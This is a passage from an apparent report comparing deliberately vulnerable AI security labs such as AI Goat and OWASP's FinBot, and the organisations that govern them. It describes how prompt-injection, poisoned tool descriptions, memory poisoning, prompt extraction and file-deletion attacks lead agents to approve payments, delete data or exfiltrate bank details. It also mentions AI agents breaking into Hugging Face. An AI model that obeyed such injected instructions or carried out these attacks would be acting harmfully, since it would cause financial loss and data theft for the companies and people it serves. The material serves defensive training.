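The same inputs always give the same flag, so the server can recalculate it when alice submits hers. Bob has a different secret, so alice's flag won't work for him. The source code contains the method but not the finished flags. The AI Security Consortium's *What is AI Goat?* therefore claims that learners can't guess the flags, share them or find them in the code. The security company Pangea reports in *Defending Against Prompt Injection* (2025) that it similarly generated a different secret phrase for each player at each level of a hosted contest.

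For Juice Shop, by contrast, OWASP's *Hosting a CTF event* tells organisers to use the same secret key in every copy, so that a central score server can recognise the flags. This is convenient for a large event, but players who solve the same challenge get the same flag and can share it.

A secret key gives limited protection on a computer that the learner controls. *CTF instructions*, a guide for OWASP's WrongSecrets training project, advises organisers to host the software where players can't read its settings, because they could otherwise extract the key. Someone running AI Goat at home could likewise look for the secrets, or rewrite an evaluator to accept everything. That hardly matters for private study, because nobody else relies on the score. If the score counts towards a grade or a job application, the instructor should run the server.

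Unique flags don't prevent learners from copying the attack, and AI Goat's repository includes full solutions. The cryptography protects only the flag, although Mohammad calls the challenges "cryptographically valid". If the evaluator wrongly accepts a failed attack, the server will still issue a valid flag.

### How often does the attack work?

A flag also shows that an attack can work, but doesn't show how reliable it is or how many attempts it took. Suppose an attack has a probability of 0.1 of succeeding on each try, and the learner makes 20 independent tries. The probability that all of them fail is 0.9^20, or about 0.12, so the probability of at least one success is about 0.88. The learner will probably earn the flag, and will get the same number of points as someone whose attack works nine times in ten.

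According to the project, Cracky takes 10 to 30 seconds to answer on a machine without a graphics processor, so 20 tries take about three to ten minutes. With a suitable graphics processor, they take a minute at most.

Repeated tries in one chat are unlikely to be independent, because earlier messages usually remain in the model's input and a previous refusal may make another one more or less likely. Learners who want to measure how often an attack works should start a new chat for each try.

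Attacks also differ in their chances of success. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports that the average success rate in NIST's agent experiments rose from 57% to 80% when testers repeated the attacks. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, just two attempts per attack would have brought the rate to about 82%. Some attacks probably worked nearly every time while others almost never did, and repetition doesn't help much with either kind.

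An unreliable attack can still be serious if the attacker can retry freely, because only one attempt has to succeed. If the first failure would alert the security team, the attacker needs an attack that works the first time. Instructors could teach this difference by asking learners to repeat a successful attack 20 times and report the number of successes along with the flag.

### What a small local model can teach

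Running Mistral on the learner's machine keeps every prompt private, which is useful to a company that wants to practise with examples based on its own systems. Nobody needs an account with a model provider, and a class can make thousands of attempts without running up a bill. After an initial download of about 4.5 GB, the lab works without the internet. If learners poison the database beyond use, they can wipe it and start again.

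A local model also makes exercises easier to repeat, because no provider can replace it. Replies to the same prompt still vary, but their probabilities stay the same unless the model or its settings change. AI Goat's default configuration specifies "mistral" without a version, so people who install it months apart may not get the same model. The setup guide also suggests switching to a smaller model, TinyLlama, if Cracky is too slow, which changes the difficulty.

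The hardware requirements can exclude some learners. The model needs at least 8 GB of free memory, and the project recommends 12 GB for installation with Docker, a tool that packages software with everything it needs to run.

The bigger drawback is that a small model with weak instructions doesn't behave much like the systems that professionals test. At level 0, Cracky reveals its whole system prompt after one blunt request. A learner who tries this on a current commercial assistant will probably get nowhere, since developers now train their models to resist such requests. A small model may also fail to follow a complicated malicious instruction that a more capable one would carry out, so the learner may abandon an attack that would work elsewhere.

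Lessons about the software around the model should transfer better. In one AI Goat lab, the learner gets Cracky to produce HTML containing a script, which then runs in the browser because the shop puts the reply on the page without sanitizing it. Replacing Mistral with a stronger model wouldn't fix that flaw, nor would it fix a knowledge base that accepts documents from anyone.

Another option is to train a model to be vulnerable. OWASP's *Basileak* is a version of the small model Falcon 7B that its developers trained to fail in particular ways over six stages. It gives a fixed refusal up to three times before it complies, to teach players that a scripted refusal won't stop a persistent attacker. The project gives its current version 74.5 out of 100 on a 50-prompt test, where a higher score means the model is more reliably exploitable. Greater reliability should mean that fewer good attacks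 fail by chance. The risk is that players get used to how Basileak responds, including its deliberate weakness to persistence, and expect other models to give in the same way.

Hosted labs can offer larger models without requiring a powerful laptop, and their operators can keep the secret keys and evaluators away from players. But the operator pays for the computing, may limit attempts, and can record everything players type. Players often can't read or repair the code, so a local lab like AI Goat is better for learning how the parts work together. A hosted lab with a current model is a better test of whether someone's attacks would work on the products that companies now use.

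## What does a vulnerable agent platform add?

Most attacks on the chatbot in earlier versions of AI Goat end with a bad reply, such as a leaked prompt or a false refund confirmation. An agent manipulated by the same kind of text may pay an invoice or delete a file. Vulnerable agent platforms let learners practise attacks that cause such actions and look for the part of the system that should have blocked the action.

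### What becomes attackable once a model can act

An agent's tool permissions limit how much damage an attack can do, and many agents have more permissions than they need. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026), who co-leads OWASP's Top 10 list for agents, gives the example of a coding assistant that holds a powerful GitHub access token. When the assistant hands a task to a second agent with few privileges of its own, the token leaks to that agent. An attacker who can send requests to the second agent can then make a private code repository public.

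Tool descriptions are another target, because anyone who can edit one can change the agent's behaviour without changing any code. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes this danger as no longer theoretical, drawing on a year of attacks on deployed agents by the company's red team.

Memory lets an attack persist after the conversation ends. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, an attacker plants false statements in the long-term memory of Google's Gemini, which then gives wrong answers weeks later. Microsoft notes that a single successful injection is enough to affect later sessions, because the agent carries the injected text into them.

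Agents that work together often exchange messages with no proof of who sent them. An attacker can register a fake agent by copying a real one's description, and the other agents will then send it their plans and instructions, which it can alter.

Finally, an attacker can leave a document or an email for a more privileged user to open. Sotiropoulos describes a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, in which the attacker emails hidden instructions to someone in a company. When an employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, Copilot uses the employee's permissions to send earlier messages and attachments out of the company.

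### How FinBot is built

FinBot simulates a financial company's vendor-payment operation. Firms register as vendors, upload documents, submit invoices and get paid, and agents make most of the decisions. According to OWASP's *FinBot CTF Is Live*, text from a vendor can reach the administrators' AI systems and other vendors' accounts. The text might be in an invoice, an uploaded file or the company's name, according to SC Media's *OWASP launches FinBot to help developers secure AI agents* (2026).

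The fullest description of the exercises is *OWASP FinBot Lab* (Oakley and Modalavalasa, 2026), from a three-hour workshop at an April 2026 summit held by SANS, a security training organisation. It lists six agents. An orchestrator passes each job to one of five specialists, which register vendors, assess invoices, check for fraud, make payments and send messages. The list omits two chat assistants, one for vendors and one for administrators, although three of the six labs attack them.

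The agents act through five MCP tool servers:

- FinDrive stores documents.
- FinStripe makes payments.
- FinMail sends email.
- TaxCalc works out tax.
- SystemUtils runs scripts and makes network requests.

Learners use five portals. In three of them, the learner acts as a vendor, an administrator or an attacker. A fourth, called Labs, is for setting up defences, and the fifth lists the challenges and keeps score. One person can therefore plant a document as a vendor and then open it as an administrator, which is hard to practise in a lab with a single chat window.

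FinBot's detectors check for outcomes, such as an approved invoice that the rules should have stopped, and award points automatically, so learners have no flags to submit. According to the guide, only the first lab's detector uses a second model as a judge. In that lab, the learner hides a request in an invoice description. The invoice agent fetches the description from the database, which puts it in the same prompt as the agent's confidential approval rules. If the agent reveals those rules in its task summary, the judge scores the leak, and the learner needs a score of at least 80 out of 100.

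The leaked rules help with the next lab. Microsoft reports that many of its highest-impact attacks on real systems also depended on first extracting details of how the system worked, and that asking the system directly often worked.

### Why brute force costs half the points

In the second lab, the learner has to get an invoice for more than $10,000 approved for a vendor that FinBot has rated low-trust. The invoice agent is prompted to send such invoices to a person for review. The learner first submits one with a plain description, which the agent will probably reject or hold. They then submit another for the same amount, due the next day, with a story about why the business urgently needs it paid.

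According to Oakley and Modalavalasa, a blunt order to ignore the rules also works, but it earns only 50 of the lab's 100 points, while a persuasive story earns all 100.

The penalty encourages learners to study the agent's rules and find a reason to approve that fits them. This skill is useful because an urgent invoice looks like ordinary business, so a guardrail that searches for suspicious wording could easily miss it. The two methods overlap, though. A false claim that the finance director has already approved the payment is a story, but the agent may treat it as an order.

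The scoring is also a poor guide to what a client would want to know. If a company's agent pays $25,000 to anyone who tells it to, the company should hear about that first, because it is the easiest attack to carry out. A learner who is used to losing points for such a direct attack may not try it.

### Deleting another vendor's file

An attacker needs hardly any persuasion in the third lab. FinDrive's web page shows each vendor only its own files, but the vendor's chat assistant can also reach FinDrive through the MCP server, which doesn't check who owns a file. The server trusts the assistant's session, which has access to the whole platform.

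The learner registers two or three vendors, uploads a few files for each, and switches back to the first vendor. The web page shows only that vendor's files, but when the learner asks the assistant what is stored in FinDrive, its answer can include the others' files. The learner then asks it to delete one of the other vendors' files. The assistant calls the delete tool, the server accepts the call, and the file is deleted.

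Web security testers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference. The application accepts the identifier of a file or record without checking whether the user has permission to access it. In FinBot, the agent lets an ordinary vendor reach the flaw, which the web page would have prevented.

The detector decides whether the attack worked by comparing the deleted file's owner with the vendor in the learner's session. FinDrive should have made the same comparison before it deleted anything. A cautious model might refuse the request on some attempts, but without this check in FinDrive, the next attempt could still succeed.

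### Sending out vendor data during a routine request

The fourth lab attacks an administrator's assistant, the Finance Co-Pilot, without sending it a single suspicious message. The chain runs as follows:

1. In the attacker's portal, the learner edits the description of FinMail's email tool so that it presents some extra steps as a compliance requirement.
2. The learner switches to the administrator's portal and asks the Co-Pilot to notify vendors about something routine, such as a holiday in the payment schedule.
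3. The Co-Pilot reads the tool's description and treats the extra steps as part of sending an email.
4. It looks up the vendors' records, which include tax numbers and bank details.
5. It puts those details in the email and sends a hidden copy to the attacker.
6. It uses a network tool to send the data to an outside address as well.

The email tool's code hasn't changed, so testing it wouldn't reveal the attack, and the administrator has done nothing unusual. The attack works because nobody verified the description and because the Co-Pilot can both read bank details and send data out of the company. Removing the network tool would prevent step 6, but the hidden copy would still reach the attacker.

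FinBot lets the learner edit the description. A real attacker would have to gain that ability, for example by publishing a malicious tool and waiting for people to install it. Microsoft reports that the marketplace for OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that inspired GitHub's ProdBot, contained 336 malicious plugins.

The detector for this lab may award points too easily. It requires both an altered description and sensitive vendor data in an outgoing message, but it checks for them separately, and email addresses count as sensitive data. As the guide describes the test, a learner could make a harmless edit to the description, have the Co-Pilot send a notice that happens to mention a vendor's own address, and get the points without causing the leak.

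The fifth lab is about running malicious scripts on the server. In its optional advanced version, the attack happens after the attacker has left. A vendor uploads a compliance document containing instructions that a human reader can't see. When an administrator asks the Co-Pilot to review the vendor's documents, perhaps days later, the Co-Pilot follows the instructions and runs a script. The same file can affect every administrator who has the Co-Pilot review it.

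### Checking each tool call

After five labs on attack, the learner spends the last one on defence. Before an agent calls a tool, FinBot sends a webhook, which is an automatic message, to a web address the learner has entered in the Labs portal. The message contains the tool's name and arguments, such as the recipient, subject and body of an email. The service at that address inspects the call and returns "allow" or "block".

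The guardrail only needs to recognise the dangerous action, not the trick that led the agent to take it. Oakley and Modalavalasa say that every attack in the first five labs ends in a tool call, but the first lab may be an exception. Its attack leaks confidential rules in a task summary, which a webhook that watches for payments, deletions and outgoing data could miss.

Learners have to make the webhook return "block" when the invoice agent tries to approve an invoice. The instructors supply a shared service that runs on Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI models, so learners only have to enter its address and switch the check on. According to the lab guide, the guardrail is passive, so FinBot records the verdict but still runs the tool. A learner who looks up the invoice afterwards should therefore find it approved, although the workshop slides describe the result as "Invoice approval prevented".

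The exercise also doesn't measure false alarms. A small, legitimate invoice is enough to complete it, and a service that blocked every approval would pass, even though it would stop all legitimate payments to vendors. A bonus challenge called Carte Noire is closer to a real design problem because the webhook has to block the tools that are sending out personal data.

In *Perfectly Compliant, Completely Compromised*, Modalavalasa describes a demonstration in which he defends against a poisoned tool description with a webhook of about 40 lines. He leaves the poisoned description in place and repeats the same request. The webhook allows the ordinary lookups and blocks the outgoing data. This is the speaker's own account, and he wrote the defence knowing exactly which attack it would face. Guardrails did much worse against people who could adapt. In *Lessons from the Blue41 x OWASP workshop on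 breaking AI guardrails*, Van hamme (2025) reports that participants who attacked each other's guardrails broke every one within 40 minutes.

### Why authorisation belongs at the tool

The workshop's closing advice is to enforce permissions in the tool itself, which Juice Shop's coupon tool also needed. Oakley and Modalavalasa call policies in a prompt "guidelines, not enforcement".

File deletion shows why the location of the check matters. The webhook's message identifies the session, the tool and the arguments, but its standard fields don't include the file's owner, so the webhook service would have to look up the owner to block the deletion. FinDrive needs that information anyway to decide which files to show on its web page. A check in FinDrive would also cover every agent that uses the tool, including any the company adds later.

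The tool has to get the vendor's identity from the login session. If the model passes it as an argument instead, an attacker can try to get the model to pass another vendor's identity.

Invoices need a similar check. Open Agent AI Security used an automated tool to analyze FinBot's code and found that the function for approving an invoice marked it as paid without checking the amount or the vendor's status. The analysis appears to cover the earlier demonstration version. If that function refused large payments to low-trust vendors unless a person had signed them off, it would stop the attack whether the learner used the blunt order or the persuasive story.

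Authorisation at the tool is much less effective against the poisoned email description. An administrator's assistant may well need to read vendors' records and send them email, so each call could pass a permission check. Sotiropoulos describes this as a general problem with agents, since an attacker can cause harm by getting them to use permitted tools in a particular sequence. A webhook receives the recipient and body of each email, so it can detect bank details going to an outside address.

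Catching the altered description before any agent loads it would be better still. Microsoft recommends treating tool descriptions as code, by pinning the version in use and monitoring it for changes. FinBot's core labs have learners poison a description but not detect or repair one.

### AI Goat 2.0

AI Goat added agents in October 2026. According to the AI Security Consortium's *Announcing AI Goat v2.0* (2026), version 0.3 had 17 labs, all attacks on the chatbot, and version 2.0 has 46. Of these, 23 follow OWASP's list for LLM applications, 12 follow its list for agents and 11 follow its beta list for MCP. The shop now has an agent with tools and a memory, and four MCP servers that run on the learner's computer. These figures and descriptions are the project's own.

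The three levels of defence, which used to apply only to the chatbot, now apply to every part of the system that learners can attack. The developers have rebuilt them from 19 "composable" controls, which are separate checks that can be combined. If learners can switch these controls on one at a time, they can find out which one stopped an attack, which they couldn't do with the old levels.

AI Goat's capstone exercise, the Agentic Kill Chain, starts with a poisoned product review and ends with a compromised shop agent. In security, a "kill chain" is the sequence of steps in an attack. NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* uses one to find where defenders can break the sequence, and starts from the principle "Assume prompt injection". AI Goat learners replay their chain in Vulnerable, Defended and Guardrailed modes. If the agent still reads the poisoned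 review in Defended mode but no longer acts on it, the learner knows roughly where the defence worked.

Chance makes such comparisons harder for a chain than for a single prompt. If a chain has four steps that depend on the model, and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only about 41% of the time, even with no defences. It would fail three times in a row by chance about one time in five, so three failed replays in Defended mode are only weak evidence that the defences work.

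In a course for DEF CON, AI Goat's creators also teach a five-stage attack chain against a recruiting assistant. A single uploaded document delivers an indirect prompt injection, a poisoned tool description and an instruction that stays dormant in the agent's memory. Combining them lets learners see how one kind of attack sets up the next.

AI Goat still runs locally, but learners can now avoid its hardware requirements by running it in Google Colab, which sends their prompts to Google's computers. FinBot's hosted version needs only a browser. In Bishop Fox's *Otto Support*, learners connect their own AI assistant, such as Claude Code, to a vulnerable MCP server. This lets them practise with a tool they may use at work, although the difficulty presumably depends on which assistant they use.

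### What building labs around a Top 10 list does

Both platforms organise their exercises by OWASP's lists. The table shows how Oakley and Modalavalasa match the six workshop labs to the list for agents.

| Risk in OWASP's list for agents | What goes wrong | FinBot workshop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal hijack | An attacker changes what the agent is trying to do | Labs 1, 2 and 5 |
| 2. Tool misuse | The agent uses a permitted tool harmfully | Labs 3 and 4 |
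| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with authority the user lacks | Lab 3 |
| 4. Supply chain | A tool or its description is malicious | Lab 4 |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent runs an attacker's code | Lab 5 |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | False information affects later decisions | Bonus challenge |
| 7. Insecure messages between agents | An attacker forges or alters a message | None |
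| 8. Cascading failures | One agent's error spreads to others | Bonus challenge |
| 9. Exploiting human trust | A person approves something harmful on an agent's advice | None |
| 10. Rogue agents | A compromised agent acts on its own | None |

A shared list lets people who have never met use the same names for the same problems. An instructor who wants a lab on tool misuse can look for one on either platform, and a security team can use the same term in a report. The list also makes gaps visible. For example, the table shows that the workshop has no exercise on forged messages between agents, even though FinBot has six agents that work together.

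The numbers can cause confusion when a list changes. The workshop guide and the older AI Goat labs use the 2025 numbering for LLM applications, in which number 3 is supply chain. Since August 2026, number 3 has been excessive agency, so "LLM03" in a learner's notes from April is now ambiguous without the year.

A platform can also cover a category with very little material. AI Goat has 12 labs for the ten agent risks, so if each risk has at least one lab, at least eight have only one. A single lab on memory poisoning can show that it happens, but the learner sees one kind of memory and one way to poison it. Lab labels can give away part of the answer too. A learner who opens a lab under "supply chain" already has a reason to inspect the tool descriptions, while professional testers have to work out where to look. AI Goat 2.0 has a new workbench for threat modelling (working out who might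 attack a system and how), which may give learners some practice at deciding where to look.

The more serious risk is that learners mistake the list for a complete account of what goes wrong. The workshop slides describe the five categories in the core labs as the most actively exploited in real systems, without citing data. Microsoft's red team, however, most consistently exploited failures in human approval. Its testers wore people down with repeated requests, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to need review. The nearest category in OWASP's list is number 9, which the workshop leaves out. Microsoft describes frequencies only in words, and its engagements may not be typical, but its evidence comes from attacks on deployed agents.

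Human approval may be missing partly because it is hard to turn into a lab exercise. A FinBot learner plays both the attacker and the administrator, so they can't be fooled by a request they wrote themselves. A realistic exercise would need a second person who has many requests to review, most of them legitimate, and doesn't know which one is the attack.

Microsoft's update also added attacks that hide instructions in what an agent sees on a screen, and attacks that gradually bias a long session even though no single message looks wrong. Some of these fit under one of OWASP's broad headings, so a platform could claim to cover that heading without including them. Microsoft calls its taxonomy "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist" and advises developers to ask whether each failure could happen in their system and what would detect or prevent it.

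## Who runs the platforms, and who decides?

OWASP, a large foundation with written voting rules, develops FinBot, while AI Goat belongs to two people. Alliances of companies, such as the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), have far more corporate backing than either project but mostly publish guidance and tools. Other practice platforms, including Dreadnode's Crucible, each belong to a single company.

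| Organisation | Who may take part | Who has the final say | Who pays | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP GenAI Security Project | Anyone | Its board and core team | Sponsors, though much of the work is voluntary | Risk lists, guides and FinBot |
| AI Security Consortium | Anyone whose changes the project accepts | Apparently its two owners | It names no funder | AI Goat |
| CoSAI | Anyone | A board on which sponsors have seats | Sponsors | Papers and a risk framework |
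| AI working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) | Anyone | The foundation's technical council approves the group | Member companies and grants | Recommendations and supply chain security work |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Organisations that its host, the Linux Foundation, approves | The Linux Foundation oversees it | Companies contribute tools | Shared tools and a draft scheme for reporting incidents |
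| A company such as Dreadnode | Whoever the company allows | The company | The company | Exercises |

### OWASP: anyone can discuss, few can vote

OWASP's members elect seven people to run the foundation for two-year terms. According to OWASP's *Global Board*, these seven set its policies and annual budget, generally at monthly public meetings. The GenAI Security Project, which grew out of the Top 10 list for LLM applications, also has its own board. In February 2025, Starr Brown told the Global Board that the list's core team wanted the new name, writing in an email thread started by Springett (2025), *Flagship status for two AI projects*. The team planned to use both names for a year so that the public would still recognise the list.

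The project divides its work into initiatives, each with its own goals and deliverables. FinBot belongs to the Agentic Security Initiative, for example. OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Project Governance* gives binding votes to the project's board and its core team. The core team, made up of the initiative leads and people the board has appointed to particular roles, coordinates the work and votes on new initiatives. The board approves budgets, settles disputes and deals with sponsors.

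Most decisions don't need a vote, because the project uses a procedure called lazy consensus. Suppose a volunteer wants to change how FinBot scores an exercise. They describe the idea on Slack or submit the code, then wait at least 72 hours. If nobody objects, they can treat the change as approved. If somebody objects and discussion doesn't settle it, the question goes to the initiative lead, then the core team, and finally the board. Anything that affects the project's strategy or legal standing needs a vote.

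The waiting period gives people in other time zones a chance to respond. It still favours those who check Slack every couple of days, because silence counts as agreement. A volunteer who is away for a week can miss the chance to object to a decision.

Starting an initiative takes longer. The proposer writes a page or two covering the goals, the roadmap and who will do the work. The core team aims to review the proposal within four weeks. The core team and the board then vote, and a simple majority is enough to approve it. The proposal can ask for money, but it should also include a "$0 version".

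This rule means an initiative can start in some form even if no sponsor likes it. It also makes the initiative depend on volunteers, which suits a written guide better than a hosted platform that has to run an LLM whenever somebody plays. The board can remove an initiative if it becomes inactive, or if its lead leaves and nobody takes over.

Contributors have little say over who gets a vote. The board and core team elect new board members. The board appoints part of the core team, and the rest are the leads of initiatives that both groups have approved. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Becoming a Project Contributor* encourages contributors to join the foundation but doesn't require it. Someone could write much of FinBot and have no vote in either the project or the foundation.

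The project calls its system meritocratic because people earn authority through sustained work. CyberRisk Alliance's *Scott Clinton*, a conference biography of the project's co-chair, claims more than 20,000 members and 140 sponsors. A good argument for tying votes to work is that, if all of those members could vote, people who had contributed nothing could outvote those who maintain the project. But the existing leaders decide whose work has earned a vote, and the board can rewrite the governance rules on its own at any time.

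### FinBot, from demo to live platform

The GenAI project had already published a working demonstration of FinBot when OWASP invited volunteers to a kick-off call for the workstream that would develop it. The invitation linked to the demonstration, so volunteers could begin by improving existing software instead of agreeing on a design from scratch.

By February 2026 the workstream had a weekly call and a public page for recruits. OWASP asked recruits to introduce themselves on Slack, apply for a role and pick up a task. It set no minimum hours but asked them to be realistic about their availability, since teammates would depend on them. The page also linked to a live system, two months before OWASP released the full platform.

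The page lists five leads, including the founders, Oakley and Howe. Sai Modalavalasa guides the technical design, Carolina Steadham is responsible for quality, and Abigail Dede Okley manages the project and its volunteers under the title "Chief Cat Herder".

The governance rules give votes to initiative leads and don't mention workstreams, so FinBot's leads don't seem to have a binding vote in the GenAI project unless they also hold another position there. This may matter little from day to day, since a new lab or a bug fix is unlikely to affect the project's strategy and the people on the weekly call can probably settle it themselves. It would matter more if FinBot needed a large budget, or if its leads wanted to take it out of OWASP.

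### AI Goat's two owners

The AI Security Consortium lists individuals, although its name suggests an association of organisations. In May 2026, AI Goat's website listed its creators, Mohammad and Nalinikanth M, as the project's two owners and gave the number of contributors as four. That number covers everyone who had contributed on GitHub, so it probably includes the owners and leaves two outside contributors. Version 2.0 came out in October, and the number may have grown since.

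Mohammad leads the architecture and overall direction, while Nalinikanth M shapes the labs, challenges and defences. Anyone can copy the code, change it and ask the project to accept the change by submitting a pull request. People whose changes are accepted get a permanent place on the website. The README links to a governance file, but the website's instructions for contributors don't describe a vote or a way to become an owner.

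Two owners who agree can move quickly because they don't have to wait 72 hours for objections or four weeks for a review. This may have helped them add so many labs in version 2.0. But the project depends on both of them staying interested and getting along. OWASP has a board above FinBot's leads that could at least look for replacements.

The owners also have legal means of keeping control. According to the README by Mohammad and his co-creator, most of the application's code has a permissive licence, but commercial use of the challenges and teaching material requires permission. The README also claims "AI Goat" as the consortium's registered trademark. A contributor who fell out with the owners could continue developing the code under a new name, but would need the owners' agreement to sell courses based on the existing exercises.

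### What the company alliances produce

CoSAI began in July 2024 under OASIS Open, a non-profit that develops technical standards. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, listed Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal as the founding "premier sponsors". Other founding sponsors included Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco and OpenAI. In its charter, CoSAI (2024) said developers had to work with a patchwork of inconsistent guidelines.

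Anyone can contribute to CoSAI's work without paying, according to CoSAI's *Get Involved*, but sponsors get more influence because they can have representatives on both the governing board and the technical steering committee. Under CoSAI's *Mission and Scope*, the board controls the budget and the workstreams, approves official publications and appoints the maintainers. The steering committee has seats for academics, non-profits and governments, but on technical matters it only advises the board.

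CoSAI mostly produces written guidance. One workstream covers the AI supply chain, and another is developing a framework to help defenders decide what to invest in. A third is writing a taxonomy of risks and controls, with a checklist, according to CoSAI. The public repositories that CoSAI had updated most recently by the end of May 2026 contained a risk map, the workstreams' material and a program that turns papers into PDFs, but no system that people can practise attacking.

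OpenSSF is a Linux Foundation initiative that works on the security of open-source software. Its technical council approved a working group on AI and machine learning in September 2023. Anyone can join the group's meetings, which are held every two weeks. Under its charter, the group's job is to collect recommendations in one place on using AI securely and on using AI to secure other software, so that different groups don't duplicate each other's work. OpenSSF says the group's interests include tracking vulnerabilities in models and providing evidence of where a model came from.

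OpenSSF as a whole also produces software. Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Notes Quarter of Growth with New Members* (2026) reports a new guide to writing secure Python code and the addition of OSS-CRS to OpenSSF's "sandbox", which is a stage for young projects rather than a place to practise attacks. OSS-CRS works on cyber reasoning systems, which find and repair software flaws automatically.

NVIDIA announced the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, soon after AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* argues from this incident that defenders need models they can run themselves. Commercial AI tools refused to help with parts of the investigation because they couldn't tell defenders from attackers. Hugging Face then ran an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on its own computers to analyse more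 than 17,000 actions by the intruders. (Open-weight means that anyone can download the trained model.)

The alliance grew quickly. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported more than 120 members after one week. Companies have contributed or offered various tools:

- NVIDIA's NOOA is a framework for building agents that are easier to test and audit.
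- Microsoft's MDASH uses several agents to find software bugs and prove that an attacker could exploit them.
- HPE works on ways for programs and agents to prove their identity.
- Hugging Face developed Safetensors, a file format that prevents a downloaded model from running hidden code.

Some of these would be useful to somebody building a practice target, but none is itself a practice target. In its announcement, NVIDIA, the alliance's founder, also urges companies and governments to invest in attack simulators and red-teaming tools. It evidently sees a need for this kind of infrastructure, but the announcement doesn't offer a practice target.

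The alliance's first joint project is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Organisations would confidentially report AI incidents and near misses, and the alliance would then warn anyone affected and turn repeated failures into recommended defences. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presented SAFE as a draft for public comment, and it was the only current proposal on the alliance's website in early September.

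SAFE could help training platforms more than anything else the alliances have proposed. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that SAFE's results could include reusable tests and detection rules. If several companies reported that agents had escaped from test environments through the same kind of network setting, a lab designer could build an exercise around that setting. Incident reports could also show which risks attackers exploit most, which is data that FinBot's workshop lacked. But companies will report incidents only if they trust SAFE to keep secrets, and the details they most want to keep secret may be the ones a designer needs.

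None of the three alliances appears to have built a deliberately vulnerable platform, possibly because of how they are organised. Rival companies can agree on a paper and move on, but a practice target needs maintainers for as long as people use it. A realistic target also shows how a recognisable kind of product fails, and a sponsor that sells such a product may not want to fund one. The alliances haven't given either reason.

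They may also see no need to build what OWASP already offers. OWASP, which runs FinBot, has joined CoSAI's steering committee, so the two organisations have a direct connection.

### Platforms that belong to one company

Decisions are much simpler when one company owns the platform. The security company SECFORCE created LLMGoat, an open-source target with ten challenges, one for each entry in OWASP's list for LLM applications. SECFORCE didn't need a seat on any OWASP board to use the list, and LLMGoat suggests how much a small team can do without a consortium. PortSwigger's labs, GitHub's Secure Code Game and Bishop Fox's Otto Support are also company projects.

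The owner pays for the platform, so it can change the exercises or close the platform. Learners can keep using an open-source target like LLMGoat after its owner loses interest, because they have the code. They can't do that with a hosted service such as Crucible unless the company releases the software behind it.

A company usually has a commercial reason to offer free training. It may want to advertise its consultants, recruit staff or learn from the attacks that people send. That doesn't make the exercises bad, but learners can find it harder to see whose interests are involved when the training carries a consortium's name rather than a single company's.

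### Are the consortia neutral?

People usually call a consortium neutral when no single company controls it. CoSAI meets this test fairly well because its members Google and Microsoft compete, so each has a reason to object if the other tries to turn an official paper into an advertisement.

The competition gives much less protection to people outside the group. For example, model developers might all prefer guidance that makes their customers responsible for preventing prompt injection. Competition among them wouldn't stop that, and the academics and non-profits on the steering committee could advise against it but not veto it. The rules do little to prevent such slanted guidance, though there is no evidence that CoSAI has published any.

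The neutrality of the Open Secure AI Alliance has been questioned more openly. On 2 September 2026, about five weeks after the launch, the Linux Foundation took over the alliance's governance and promised it a neutral home. The foundation now vets new members, and NVIDIA no longer runs the alliance. But the foundation had already taken a side in the dispute over open models when it published the statement *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) on the day of the launch.

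That dispute is partly about regulation. In its announcement, NVIDIA tells policymakers that blanket restrictions on open frontier systems would weaken cyber defence. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) quotes Mark Weatherford, NVIDIA's head of cybersecurity policy, as saying the company was trying to "get in front of this conversation" about new laws. NVIDIA also sells the chips that companies use to run open models, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* lists wider competition in chips as a benefit of open models.

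NVIDIA's interest doesn't make its argument wrong, and the Hugging Face investigation gives it reasonable support. But people who worry more about misuse of open models won't see the alliance as neutral, whoever hosts it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave this worry as his reason for not joining, according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*. He called for mandatory safety tests for all models, open or closed.

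Google, Meta and OpenAI haven't joined either, which is harder to explain because all three have released open-weight models. Tech.eu cites an earlier report that Google and OpenAI signed the open letter that led to the alliance. When asked about OpenAI, Weatherford said that some big companies hadn't signed up and that "hundreds and hundreds" of applicants were waiting for approval. He didn't say whether OpenAI was one of them.

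Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were all founding sponsors of CoSAI, and CoSAI's *Leadership Team* includes a representative from Meta, so a general refusal to work with rivals can't be the explanation. Eight of the 14 founding sponsors that MeriTalk named are also on NVIDIA's list of alliance partners. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that gave a total of $12.5 million for open-source security in March 2026, money that OpenSSF helps to manage. The same companies therefore pay for or lead several of the supposedly separate groups, so a recommendation that all of the groups make may not have much independent support.

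SAFE could create a more specific conflict of interest. NVIDIA, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, although anyone could comment on GitHub. THE Journal reports that an incident review would ask whether a cloud, evaluation or tool provider had undermined the expected safeguards. The proposal invites these providers to join, so a company could belong to the body that judges its own mistake. Government bodies and independent researchers could also join, which would help if they had authority over the reviews.

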